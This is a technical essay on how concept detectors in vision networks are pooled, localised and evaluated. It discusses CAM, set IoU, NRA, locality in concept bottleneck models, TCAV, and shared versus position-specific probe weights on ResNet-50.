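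However, an average position can be right by accident when attention is split between two distant spots on either side of the correct point. Ramachandram discourages this with a small penalty for spread-out attention. The model also has a term that depends on absolute map coordinates and favours the positions where each part usually appears. A beak in an unusual corner of the image therefore scores lower than the same beak in a usual position, so the model loses the equivariance that a shared kernel has by construction.

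## Turning the soft mask into a yes-or-no answer and scoring it

A trained kernel produces one score for every map position. Deciding whether a concept is present requires reducing these scores to a single number (global pooling) and comparing that number with a cut-off. Pooling makes the answer independent of where the concept is, but some forms of pooling make it depend on how large the concept is.

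### Maximum, mean and forms in between

Suppose a 7 × 7 map scores 4 at every position on the concept and −1 everywhere else. If the concept covers $k$ positions, the mean is $(5k-49)/49$. That gives −0.80 for two positions and +0.02 for ten, while the maximum is 4 in both cases. With a cut-off of zero, the mean misses any concept that covers less than about a fifth of the map. Lowering the cut-off to −0.9 would detect the two-position concept, but a picture without the concept would also pass if its background scored −0.8 instead of −1.

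The maximum has the opposite weakness, because one false peak is enough to give a wrong answer. If each of 49 background positions independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the cut-off, 39% of images without the concept would produce a false alarm. Scores at neighbouring positions are correlated, so the real rate would be lower, but it would still grow with the number of positions. The cut-off should therefore be based on the maxima of whole validation images, not on the scores of single positions.

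Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, had the same problem when they wanted one alarm per image. For every pixel, they computed how strongly an object detector's output breaks the rule that limbs belong to a person. Taking the maximum over the image made the alarm sensitive to isolated pixels, while the mean depended on the ratio of suspicious to unsuspicious pixels. They instead averaged the values in windows of 33 × 33 pixels, about as tall as a head in their test images, and took the maximum of those averages.

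Log-sum-exp pooling moves smoothly between the two extremes:

$$s = \frac{1}{r}\log\Big(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} e^{\,r\,s_{i,j}}\Big).$$

Log-sum-exp pooling combines the scores $s_{ij}$ in an $H \times W$ map into a single score, $\frac{1}{r}\log\left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} e^{r s_{ij}}\right)$, which approaches their mean as $r$ goes to zero and their maximum as $r$ grows. *ChestX-ray8* (2017) used it to locate diseases in chest X-rays with a network trained on image-level labels. *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore, 2021) writes the same formula with a temperature, $1/r$, which the network can learn. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), on tiny objects in large images, leaves out the division by $HW$. With $r=1$, a map of 49 scores of −1 then pools to +2.89 instead of −1, and the right cut-off would change with the size of the map.

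*Weakly Supervised Lesion Localization With Probabilistic-CAM Pooling* (2020) lists further pooling variants. Exponential pooling takes a weighted mean in which each score's weight is proportional to its exponential. Attention pooling learns to compute the weights from the activations, and is translation invariant as long as the weights don't depend on coordinates.

The table applies these forms to the example map, with the two positions side by side and the ten in a 2 × 5 block.

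| Pooling | No position | 1 position | 2 positions | 10 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.80 | 0.02 |
| Maximum of 3 × 3 means | −1.00 | −0.44 | 0.11 | 2.33 |
| Log-sum-exp, $r=1$ | −1.00 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 2.44 |
| Log-sum-exp, $r=3$ | −1.00 | 2.70 | 2.93 | 3.47 |
| Exponential | −1.00 | 2.78 | 3.32 | 3.87 |
| Maximum | −1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With a cut-off of zero, only the local means reject a single high position but accept a pair. Whether this helps depends on whether the concept can be as small as one position.

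Recent evidence favours the maximum for detecting presence. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared pooling methods on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that also accepts images. It reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of images containing the concept that the detector finds). On MS COCO, the maximum reached 0.83 and the mean 0.67. The gap was smaller on PASCAL (0.82 against 0.71) and on the surface materials in OpenSurfaces (0.57 against 0.51). Each method had its own layer and cut-off for every concept, so an unsuitable cut-off can't explain these gaps.

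Detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of scores on the concept exceeded the cut-off. Many of the other scores resembled background scores. On OpenSurfaces, even in the best layers, only about 40% of positions on a concept scored above the 98th percentile for positions in images without it. Goldberg and colleagues attribute this pattern to attention, which enlarges the gaps between scores that are already high. Ordinary convolutional networks have no attention, so taking the maximum score may have less of an advantage in them.

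### Average pooling and the extent of an object

If a detector trains on image-level labels, pooling also determines which positions the training corrects. Maximum pooling applies the whole correction to one position, while average pooling spreads it equally over all positions. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) therefore predicts that maximum pooling will produce maps that highlight an object's most distinctive part, and that average pooling will produce maps that cover the whole object and some related background.

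The best-known version of this argument is in Zhou, Khosla and colleagues' *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). They trained image classifiers whose class score is a weighted sum of channel averages. Applying the same weights at each position gives a class activation map (CAM), which is the score map of a 1 × 1 kernel. They argued that averaging encourages high scores across the whole object, because low scores anywhere on it reduce the mean but don't affect the maximum. The mean doesn't guarantee this, however, since one score of 49 and 48 zeros have the same mean as 49 scores of 1.

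The experiment used GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. An image counts as a localisation error unless one of the top five predictions has both the right class and an acceptable box.

| Pooling | Top-5 classification error | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 43.00% |
| Maximum | 13.9% | 45.26% |

Among images with the right class in the top five, about 66% had an acceptable box with mean pooling and 64% with maximum pooling. The difference is in the expected direction but small. Zhou and colleagues also cut every map at 20% of its highest value, which would favour mean pooling if maximum pooling produces narrower peaks.

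Later work found that average pooling can restrict a map to a small part of the object. *LID 2020* (2020), the report on a challenge in learning from imperfect labels, describes a prize-winning entry by a team at Seoul National University that identified three causes of this problem. Average pooling gives too much weight to channels that are active in a small area, some channels have negative weights inside the object, and a cut-off relative to the map's highest value is unstable.

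*Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) explains the first cause. Suppose one channel reaches 10 at 4 of 49 positions and another reaches 10 at 24 different positions. Their averages are 0.82 and 4.90, so the first channel needs six times the weight to contribute equally to the class score. In the activation map, the second channel's 24 positions then reach only 17% of the maximum, below a cut-off of 20%. The Seoul team averaged only activations above a threshold, set negative weights to zero, and used a percentile of the map as the reference for the cut-off. Net2Vec's presence classifier also trains on channel averages, so it could have the first problem too. Training on pixel masks avoids this problem because every position has its own label.

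*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) tested CAM and several successors under equal conditions and found no significant improvement over CAM. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) includes a table of these results, in which CAM averages 61.2 and five later methods average between 59.2 and 60.9. Methods trained on a small number of location labels did better than all of them. *Region-CAM* (2025) reported better localisation with the VGG16 classifier than three newer CAM variants at every cut-off, but didn't include the original CAM in that comparison.

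### From a map to coordinates

To locate the concept, researchers usually keep the positions above a cut-off, group them into connected clusters, and summarise the largest cluster by a box or a centre. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off at 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest cluster.

A relative cut-off like this can't establish presence. If the map's maximum is positive, at least one position passes, even in a picture without the concept. The cut-off also makes the size of the region depend on a single value. If an object scores 2 throughout and one position jumps to 12, the cut-off rises to 2.4 and the rest of the object disappears. One solution is to decide presence with an absolute cut-off first and use a relative one only to find the extent. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) notes that the best cut-off differs between datasets, networks and methods, so it must still be chosen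 using labelled validation images.

Keeping only the largest cluster removes small false positives, but it assumes there is only one instance and that it forms the largest cluster. Suppose a row of the map has the scores −1, 3, 1, 3, −1, with an instance at each 3. A cut-off of 0 produces one cluster, centred between the two instances. A cut-off of 2 separates them but would miss a third instance that peaks at 1.5.

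According to *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022), earlier methods compared the label with only the box around the largest cluster. The newer measure, MaxBoxAccV2, uses the best match between all predicted boxes and all true ones. It applies the best cut-off for each method and averages the results at required overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

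### Exact rules from rough masks

Rabold and colleagues needed coordinates to describe a network's decisions as logical rules. They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 to distinguish normal faces from "Picasso" faces, in which the eyes, nose and mouth have changed places. To keep the networks from telling the two classes apart by signs of editing, they covered the features of every face with skin-like texture and pasted cut-out features on top. After one pass over 18,002 images, all three networks classified more than 99% of 1,998 test images correctly.

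For each part, Rabold and colleagues used 452 images with masks for training and validation and 48 for testing. They used intersection encoding to make each detector's target. In every layer, they trained 15 detectors per part, scaled their concept vectors to equal length and averaged them. The averaged vectors worked as well as the single detectors or slightly better. In the best layers, all set IoUs exceeded 0.22, including 0.228 for noses and 0.239 for mouths in AlexNet, and 0.350 for eyes in VGG16 and 0.302 for eyes in ResNeXt. These scores would be poor if they measured how well the detectors traced each part's outline.

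To get coordinates, they took the largest cluster in each predicted mask, or the two largest for eyes, and used the midpoint of its outermost coordinates. One part counts as above another if it is higher and the sideways distance between them is at most about twice the vertical distance. "Left of" works the same way.

Aleph, a program for inductive logic programming, then searched for rules that cover as many positive examples as possible and few negative ones. It starts from one positive example, writes the most specific rule that covers that example, generalises the rule, removes the examples the generalised rule covers, and repeats. Its input was 100 of the 1,998 test images, the 50 in each predicted class whose network outputs were closest to 0.5.

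For VGG16 and ResNeXt, it found that an image is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose. For AlexNet, the image has to contain a nose, a mouth and another part that is above both of them and to the left of the nose, but the nose doesn't have to be above the mouth. The table compares the rules with the networks' decisions on all 1,998 images.

| Network | Agreement | Images with different answers |
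|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.05% | 19 |
| VGG16 | 99.60% | 8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.75% | 5 |

Rough masks were enough because the rules use only the relative positions of the centres. A predicted square with half the side length of the true one has an IoU of 0.25 at most, but its centre can be exactly right. The relations can also hold when the estimated centres are slightly off. If a mouth lies 40 pixels directly below a nose and each estimated centre is off by 10 pixels both vertically and sideways, the vertical distance is still at least 20 pixels and the sideways distance is at most 20, so the nose still counts as above the mouth.

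The task was also unusually easy to put into a rule. Two interchangeable eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill the four places in a face in 12 ways, and only the normal arrangement has a nose above a mouth and something above the nose. The rule for VGG16 and ResNeXt therefore defines the class. Because the networks were more than 99% accurate, any correct definition would agree with them on more than 99% of the images, however they classified them. The agreement is good evidence that the coordinates were accurate enough, but much weaker evidence that the networks classify faces by comparing the positions of the parts.

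Rabold and colleagues call the images "rather constructed" and note that their method assumes parts of nearly constant size and exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes per image. They suggest limiting the number of instances per sliding window instead of fixing it for the whole image. They also didn't test whether people understand the rules.

### What set IoU rewards

Set IoU suits outlines because it counts both missing and surplus area, but the same error costs a small concept more. If the predicted mask for a square of $n \times n$ positions is one step off to the side, the overlap is $n(n-1)$ and the union $n(n+1)$, so

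$$\text{IoU} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

Shifting a mask sideways by one cell lowers its intersection over union with the correct mask from 1 to 6/12 = 0.50 if the mask is 3 × 3, but only to 90/110 = 0.82 if it is 10 × 10. Neither error matters to someone who only wants to know whether a wheel is in the picture.

Adding up areas over the whole test set also favours large instances. Suppose a detector perfectly marks a concept that covers 100 positions in one image, but misses it entirely in ten others, where it covers 4 positions each. The detector's set IoU is 100/140 = 0.71, although it found the concept in only one image out of eleven. Averaging the IoU over images gives 0.09.

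The cut-off matters most for small parts. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid also trained detectors on EfficientDet, a smaller object-detection network than Mask R-CNN. Replacing the standard cut-off of 0.5 with one chosen on validation images raised the set IoU from 0.069 to 0.150 for wrists and from 0.059 to 0.142 for ankles, but only from 0.296 to 0.340 for eyes.

### Measuring presence and location

Precision and recall measure presence better than accuracy does, and it helps to report both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain the concept, and a detector finds 90 of them but also produces 90 false alarms. Its recall is 0.90, its precision is 0.50, and its accuracy is 90%, the same as for a detector that always outputs no. "Hit rate" needs a definition wherever it appears, because it can mean recall, but in work on localisation it usually means the share of cases in which the predicted location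 meets some further criterion.

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) uses two measures to score a soft mask's location without a cut-off. One is the energy-based pointing game (EPG), the share of the map's total value that lies inside the labelled region. A map with only one bright point inside a large object gets a perfect score, so EPG can't measure how well the map covers the object.

Their second measure, normalised region accuracy (NRA), addresses coverage. It takes the top $n$ percent of the map's pixels, computes their IoU with the label, and plots the result for every $n$. A calculation for idealised maps shows that the area under this curve alone would favour large objects.

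| Share of the image the concept covers | Area for a random map | Area for a perfect map |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.60 |

A random map for the large concept scores higher than a perfect map for the small one. NRA therefore rescales the area for each image:

$$\text{NRA} = \frac{\text{area}-\text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}}-\text{area}_{\text{random}}}.$$

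Random maps now score 0 and perfect maps score 1, whatever the size of the concept. The hit rate in this work is the share of cases with an NRA above 0.5.

CE-FAM, the method that Kuroki and Yamasaki tested with these measures, trains a side branch of an image classifier to reproduce the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It then locates a concept with a weighted sum of activation maps, using new weights for each image. On Broden with ResNet-50, the map that CE-FAM ranks first gave an NRA of 0.239 and a hit rate of 0.149. Picking the best of four candidate maps by comparing them with the label raised these scores to 0.361 and 0.247, but the label wouldn't be available in practice.

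*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measures to a method that needs no access to the classifier's activations. A language model proposes concepts, the segmentation model SAM 3 outlines them, and an editing model removes them from the image. The results below are for ImageNet-S, which adds object masks to ImageNet.

| Classifier | Method | EPG | NRA | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
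| ResNet-50 | CE-FAM | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | OCCAM | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-18 | CE-FAM | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18 | OCCAM | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | CE-FAM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| ViT-B/16 | OCCAM | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

On ResNet-50, OCCAM scores higher on EPG, while CE-FAM scores higher on NRA and hit rate, so relying on one measure would be misleading. OCCAM's scores are nearly the same for all three classifiers, probably because the outline comes from SAM 3 and the classifier only affects how bright the map is inside it. High localisation scores of this kind are weak evidence of what the classifier represents.

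Russo and colleagues also measured how much the classifier's confidence fell when they removed each concept. For ResNet-50 on Broden, removing OCCAM's regions lowered confidence by 47% on average, and removing CE-FAM's lowered it by 44%. Unlike overlap with a label, this tests whether the decision depends on the region. But the average doesn't correct for region size, and removing more of the image can be expected to lower confidence more.

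### Right answers from the wrong part of the image

A detector can be right about presence even if its evidence comes from somewhere else, a risk that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrate with probes trained on false positives. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, examined it in concept bottleneck models. A prediction respects locality if it depends only on the region needed to recognise the concept. They measured this in three ways:

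- Leakage is the largest change in a concept's prediction that an optimiser can cause by altering pixels outside its region.
- Intervention is the largest difference between predictions for real images that have the same label for that concept.
- Masking compares the effect of blacking out the concept's own region with that of blacking out another concept's region.

The first experiments used artificial images with up to eight objects, each independently a triangle or a square, so no object gave any information about another. Every network predicted the concepts perfectly, but leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. The deepest networks still had a leakage of 1.0 when networks of all depths had the same number of weights or the same receptive field. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images didn't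 bring leakage close to zero without reducing accuracy.

A network with high leakage may still use the right object in ordinary images, because the optimiser can create patterns that no camera would record. When the same seven-layer networks were tested with masking, blacking out the relevant object changed the prediction by 0.50 on average, and blacking out another object changed it by 0.05. Two newer designs had lower leakage (0.72 and 0.64), but blacking out another object changed their predictions almost as much as blacking out the relevant one (0.36 against 0.38, and 0.33 against 0.38). The newer designs are therefore more local than the seven-layer networks when measured by leakage, but less local when measured by masking.

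The problem is more serious in photographs. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, blacking out the relevant part changed the predictions by 0.113 on average, and blacking out another part changed them by 0.107. A network could still predict the colour of a tail after Raman and colleagues had covered it. On MS COCO, the corresponding values were 0.144 and 0.095. These averages include concepts absent from the image, for which masking any part may change little, so the small difference between the two values matters more than their size.

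Correlated concepts make such predictions possible. Suppose a network knows the other concepts perfectly, and $s$ of them each have a value that occurs with probability at least $\beta$ and predicts the missing concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. Raman and colleagues prove that the network can then predict the missing concept from the others alone with an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

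With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $s = 4$, this is about 11%. The second term treats the other concepts as independent. Training on more varied combinations weakens the shortcut. When the training data included half of the possible combinations, the intervention measure fell to 0.06 on the artificial images and 0.14 on the photographs.

Taking the maximum score from a shared kernel can have the same problem. The highest score identifies a position in the feature map, but in a deep layer the activations at that position can depend on most of the image. They may represent a bird's body even when the kernel detects the colour of its tail.

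In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy that requires no location labels. They cut each image into patches and use CLIP to find the concepts that best match each patch. The model uses these matches to learn a prototype, or typical feature vector, for each concept. A further loss penalises differences between the image regions a concept's prediction relies on and those that resemble its prototype.

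To test the model, they marked the areas with the strongest influence on each concept and compared them with hand-labelled points and boxes. The table gives the results, as percentages, for their model and for LfCBM, an earlier model trained without concept labels. "Point included" is the share of areas that contain the labelled point, and "box covered" is the share of the labelled box that the area covers.

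| Images | Model | Point included | IoU | Box covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | LfCBM | 65.3 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| Birds (CUB) | Locality-aware | 72.4 | 29.7 | 51.2 |
| Animals (ImageNet) | LfCBM | 56.9 | 26.3 | 40.8 |
| Animals (ImageNet) | Locality-aware | 82.4 | 28.6 | 70.1 |
| Cars | LfCBM | 38.3 | 18.2 | 26.8 |
| Cars | Locality-aware | 71.6 | 30.4 | 53.2 |
| Skin diseases | LfCBM | 86.6 | 35.3 | 46.0 |
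| Skin diseases | Locality-aware | 84.6 | 36.9 | 49.9 |

The improvement is clearest for cars. For animals, the new model covers far more of the box but its IoU rises by only about two points, so the marked areas must also have grown. The averages imply that they grew from about the size of the box to about twice that size, which makes them more likely to contain the labelled point by chance.

A second test avoids this problem by blacking out the labelled box and measuring how much of the concept's score remains. For birds, 79% remained with the locality-aware model and 87% with LfCBM. For skin diseases, the figures were 66% and 81%. The locality-aware model depends more on the right region, but most of its score remains when that region is hidden. Jeon and colleagues say the main limitation is the reliance on CLIP, which isn't optimised for identifying fine details within an image.

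## Comparing shared weights with position-specific weights

Sharing weights should help if a concept appears in many positions and the network represents it the same way in each. If the concept's position is informative, separate weights for each position could do better. We can't determine algebraically which is true of a real network, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained both versions of several detectors, which they call probes, on ResNet-50 and compared them.

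The activations come from the first block of the network's last stage. This block outputs 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, so each position-specific probe has 100,352 weights and each shared-weight probe has 2,048. The probes were tested on 148 kinds of object from Broden, each of which appears in at least 150 images and covers at least 1% of the image. Each probe was trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, then tested on 100 of each.

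### The probes, with and without sharing

The classifier probe is logistic regression on the flattened map, with image-level labels, as in TCAV. With many weights and 100 training images, it classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts. Scaling up the weights then always lowers the loss, so the length of the concept vector has no meaning. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore scale every vector to length 1.

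The pattern probe needs no optimisation. Its vector is the mean activation map of the images with the concept minus the mean map of those without it. The cut-off lies halfway between the average scores of the two groups.

The segmentation probe trains on masks, which they shrink to the 7 × 7 grid. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the channels at each position:

$$\phi_{i,j} = \sum_c v_{c,i,j}\,A_{c,i,j}.$$

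Cross-entropy then compares $\sigma(\phi_{i,j})$ with the mask at every position. After training, comparing the sum of the map with a cut-off gives a yes-or-no answer. The cut-off is set by the same halfway rule as for the pattern probe.

Two further probes combine these approaches. The mixed probe averages the trained classifier and segmentation vectors. The joint probe is a single vector trained on both losses, weighted 0.99 for the classifier loss and 0.01 for the segmentation loss.

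The translation-invariant probes use one weight per channel at every position, $v_{c,i,j} = \alpha_c$. The score for the whole image is $\sum_c \alpha_c s_c$, where $s_c$ is the total of channel $c$ over the map, so the shared classifier probe trains on 2,048 channel totals. The shared pattern probe is the position-specific vector averaged over all positions, because a difference of averages is the average of the differences. Neither version of the pattern probe depends on an optimiser, so this is the cleanest of the five comparisons.

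### The shared segmentation probe is a 1 × 1 kernel

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe the change to the segmentation probe as replacing the full sum with $\sum_c \alpha_c s_c$. But the totals $s_c$ contain no positions to compare with a mask, so during training the constraint has to apply to the map itself:

$$\phi_{i,j} = \sum_c \alpha_c\,A_{c,i,j}.$$

This is the score map of a 1 × 1 kernel without a bias. It is the same as Net2Vec's detector for outlines, except for Net2Vec's thresholds and different loss.

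Without sharing, the loss at each position depends only on that position's weights, so training splits into 49 separate logistic regressions, one per grid cell, each with 100 examples. If a concept covers 10% of the area of the images that contain it, the average cell has five positive examples from which to learn 2,048 weights, and a cell near the edge may have none. The shared kernel has the same number of weights but learns them from all 4,900 labelled cells, 245 of them positive.

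### What sharing changed

Three of the measures matter most here. Accuracy is the share of test images that the probe classifies correctly; guessing would score 0.5. For "hard accuracy", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replace the backgrounds of the test images with random images that don't contain the concept, so a probe for horses can't rely on pasture. To calculate the share of evidence inside the concept, they spread the bias evenly over the positions of the map $\phi$, keep only the positive values, and divide the sum of those inside the mask by the sum of them all.

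In the table, the value before each arrow is for position-specific weights and the value after it is for shared weights. Each value is a mean over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.004 and 0.014.

| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with replaced backgrounds | Share of evidence inside the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 → 0.848 | 0.551 → 0.571 | 0.161 → 0.186 |
| Pattern | 0.804 → 0.823 | 0.535 → 0.539 | 0.143 → 0.155 |
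| Segmentation | 0.633 → 0.728 | 0.590 → 0.607 | 0.231 → 0.225 |
| Mixed | 0.831 → 0.848 | 0.571 → 0.586 | 0.193 → 0.205 |
| Joint | 0.815 → 0.821 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.147 → 0.152 |

With shared weights, the classifier probe improved on all three measures by more than the variation between runs. The gains are small, but the shared probe has only one forty-ninth as many weights. Anything the position-specific probes learned about where objects usually appear evidently helped them less than the extra weights hurt them, at least with 50 positive images. A larger training set might narrow the gap, since the position-specific probes have more weights to fit and would benefit more from the extra data.

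Sharing helped the segmentation probe's accuracy most, as one would expect if most cells had too few positive examples. The similarity between concepts points the same way. Without sharing, the segmentation vectors for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.336, and with sharing it was 0.055. Cells near the edge are background for most objects, so their separate weights probably learned much the same "no" for every concept. (Similarity rose for the pattern and joint probes, so this isn't a general effect of sharing.)

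With shared weights, the fraction of the segmentation probe's evidence inside the concept fell from 0.231 to 0.225, about one standard deviation, so there may be no real difference. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues write that the shared versions consistently do better on this measure, but that is true only of the other four probes. A mask already specifies where the evidence should lie, so sharing may have less to correct.

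Even the shared segmentation probe is much less accurate than the classifier probe. This may be partly because it sums the map, which, like mean pooling, works poorly for small objects. Taking the maximum might suit this probe better, but this was not tested.

None of the probes comes close to relying on the object alone. When the backgrounds changed, the position-specific classifier's lead over guessing shrank from 0.329 to 0.051, and the shared classifier's from 0.348 to 0.071. Some of this loss may occur because objects on random backgrounds look unlike the photographs ResNet-50 was trained on. The shares in the last column should be compared with the fraction of the image the concept covers, which is what a map with equal evidence everywhere would score. A share of 0.186 is therefore a good result only if the object is small.

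They also measured how much each probe's score changes when they flip an image from left to right, relative to the total change in the activations. The result is 1 if the score doesn't change at all. Sharing weights across positions raised it from 0.989 to 0.995 for the classifier probe. A random direction in 100,352 dimensions would average about 0.997, so the difference between the two probes is more informative than either value alone. The shared probe's 0.005 shortfall comes from the network, because if flipping an image only flipped its activation map, the channel totals would stay the same and the result would be exactly 1.

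### Accurate probes that never saw the concept

The accuracy column deserves less trust than it usually gets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrated this with probes trained without a single image labelled as containing the concept. For horses, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without horses until it has wrongly accepted 50 of them.
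3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which contain horses.

Averaged over the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes reached 81% in this experiment and the false-positive probes reached 74%. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the false-positive probes kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over chance. This may be because the false positives showed things related to the concept. Those for "car" tended to show roads and buildings, those for "building" showed sky, and those for "dog" showed other animals.

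The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are found in the same room, had 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that accompany the concept. That seems likely, but the similarity is weaker evidence for it than the accuracy is. The first probe's outputs determined the second's training images, so the two vectors would be similar whatever the first probe had learned. For example, a probe that responded only to the shape of a horse would still produce false positives, perhaps donkeys, and a probe trained on donkeys would detect horses quite well without using pasture.

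The result shows that high accuracy doesn't imply a faithful concept vector. The gain from 0.829 to 0.848 therefore doesn't prove that the shared probe's vector is more faithful, since the probe could be more accurate because it detects roads more reliably. This is less likely for the classifier probe, because the other two columns show that its accuracy on replaced backgrounds and its share of evidence inside the object also rose.

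### Repeating the comparison on another network

Repeating the comparison requires training both versions on the same images and comparing all three measures. The main practical difficulty is the small expected difference. With 200 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.83 is about 0.027, which is larger than the 0.019 gain from sharing weights. Averaging over 148 concepts made that gain visible. For a single concept, a gain of this size would take about 3,000 test images to reach two standard errors if each probe had its own test set, and fewer if both used the same images.

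A small test set is more useful if its images are sorted by where the concept appears. A flattened probe trained mostly on objects in the middle should miss objects near the edges more often, while the shared probe should find both about equally often. This difference can be large even if the overall accuracies are close.

The choice of images without the concept also adds variation. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) kept the concept images fixed and drew new random images for each run. They proved that the variance of the concept vector falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, so four times as many images halve the typical deviation. Their experiments, which included ResNet-50, showed the same trend. Images without a concept are usually easy to find, so using more of them is a simple way to make the comparison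 more reliable.

### Spatial norms

Comparing accuracies shows whether position-specific weights help, but not what they have learned about position. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, introduced a simple picture of this. They fold a flattened concept vector back into the shape of the activation map and calculate the length of the weight vector at each position:

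$$n_{i,j} = \sqrt{\sum_c v_{c,i,j}^2}.$$

They call these lengths the spatial norms. A position with a norm near zero has almost no influence on the probe's score. Shared weights make the norms equal at every position.

Elements is a dataset generated for controlled experiments. Its images are 256 pixels wide and contain four shapes, each with its own colour and texture. For an ordinary "stripes" probe, all the shapes in the positive images are striped and can be anywhere. For "stripes left" and "stripes right", the striped shapes appear only on the named side. The researchers couldn't move the objects in photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges of each image.

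Each concept had 30 vectors, trained on the same positive images but different random negatives. When the concept could appear anywhere, the average norms were nearly uniform across positions. When it appeared on one side, the norms were high on that side and close to zero elsewhere. The "stripes left" vectors also scored images with stripes on the left clearly higher than images with stripes on the right, so they respond to the pattern's location as well as the pattern itself.

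For stripes in a late layer of ResNet-50, each individual vector had its own pattern of high and low norms across positions, which changed with the negative images and disappeared only in the average. This is expected with so few examples, because logistic regression on separable data tends towards a weighted sum of the training activations. The vector therefore reflects whatever happened to be in each part of those particular images. A single flattened probe will have one of these patterns even if its training images are perfectly balanced.

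However, a probe can have the same weight norm at every position and still treat positions differently. Take two channels and two positions, with weights (1, 0) on the left and (0, 1) on the right. Both norms are 1, but a concept that activates only the first channel scores 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Comparing the directions of the weight vectors as well as their lengths would reveal the difference. The norms also don't show whether a position counts for or against the concept. Nicolson and colleagues plot the average weight at each position to show this, but they prefer the norm as a measure of influence because large positive and negative weights can average to zero.

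### What left- and right-biased vectors reveal about the network

The spatial norms of a one-sided probe mainly describe its training images. They also show that the activation map preserves an object's location, but this is true of any convolutional network, even one that treats all locations identically. To find out whether the network's decisions depend on location, Nicolson and colleagues used the sensitivity test that Kim and colleagues designed for concept vectors.

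Let $\mathbf{g}_{i,j}$ be the gradient of a class's output with respect to the activations at position $(i,j)$, meaning the rate at which the output changes as each activation there increases. The image's sensitivity to the concept is

$$S = \sum_{i,j} \mathbf{g}_{i,j}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{i,j},$$

which is positive if a small step in the direction of the concept vector raises the output. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive. A score near 1 means that the concept almost always supports the class, and about 0.5 is typical of a random vector.

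Nicolson and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on a version of Elements with classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". They compared the scores of each concept's vectors with those of random vectors, and counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.01. For "striped triangles on the left", the scores were high for "stripes", "triangle", "stripes left" and "triangle left", but the scores for "stripes right" and "triangle right" often didn't differ significantly from the random baseline. The researchers conclude that the network isn't translation invariant for these concepts.

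The conclusion is certainly right, because a network can't learn these classes without using the object's position. The experiment is best seen as a check that the test finds a dependence already known to exist. The same pattern of scores would be harder to interpret on a network whose behaviour is unknown, since a translation-invariant network can also produce it if the object is on the same side in all of the class's images.

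Suppose the layers above the map take the maximum of one channel over four positions. If an image gives the activations 0, 3, 0, 0, the gradient is 0, 1, 0, 0, because only the largest value affects the output. A left-biased vector of 1, 1, 0, 0 then has a sensitivity of 1, and a right-biased vector of 0, 0, 1, 1 has a sensitivity of 0. If every image in the class has its object on the left, the TCAV scores are 1 and 0, even though the maximum does not depend on position. If the object is on the left in half of the images and on the right in the other half, both scores are 0.5. A difference between the left and right scores is therefore weak evidence about the network unless object positions are balanced across the class images.

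The choice of layer also matters. In both convolutional networks that Nicolson and colleagues studied, only average pooling and a linear layer follow the last convolutional layer. The gradient at that layer is therefore the same at every position and for every image, so $S$ depends only on the sum of the concept vector over all positions. A left-biased and a right-biased vector with the same channel weights would get identical scores. The TCAV score of any single vector in that layer is also exactly 0 or 1, which is why Nicolson and colleagues left the layer out.

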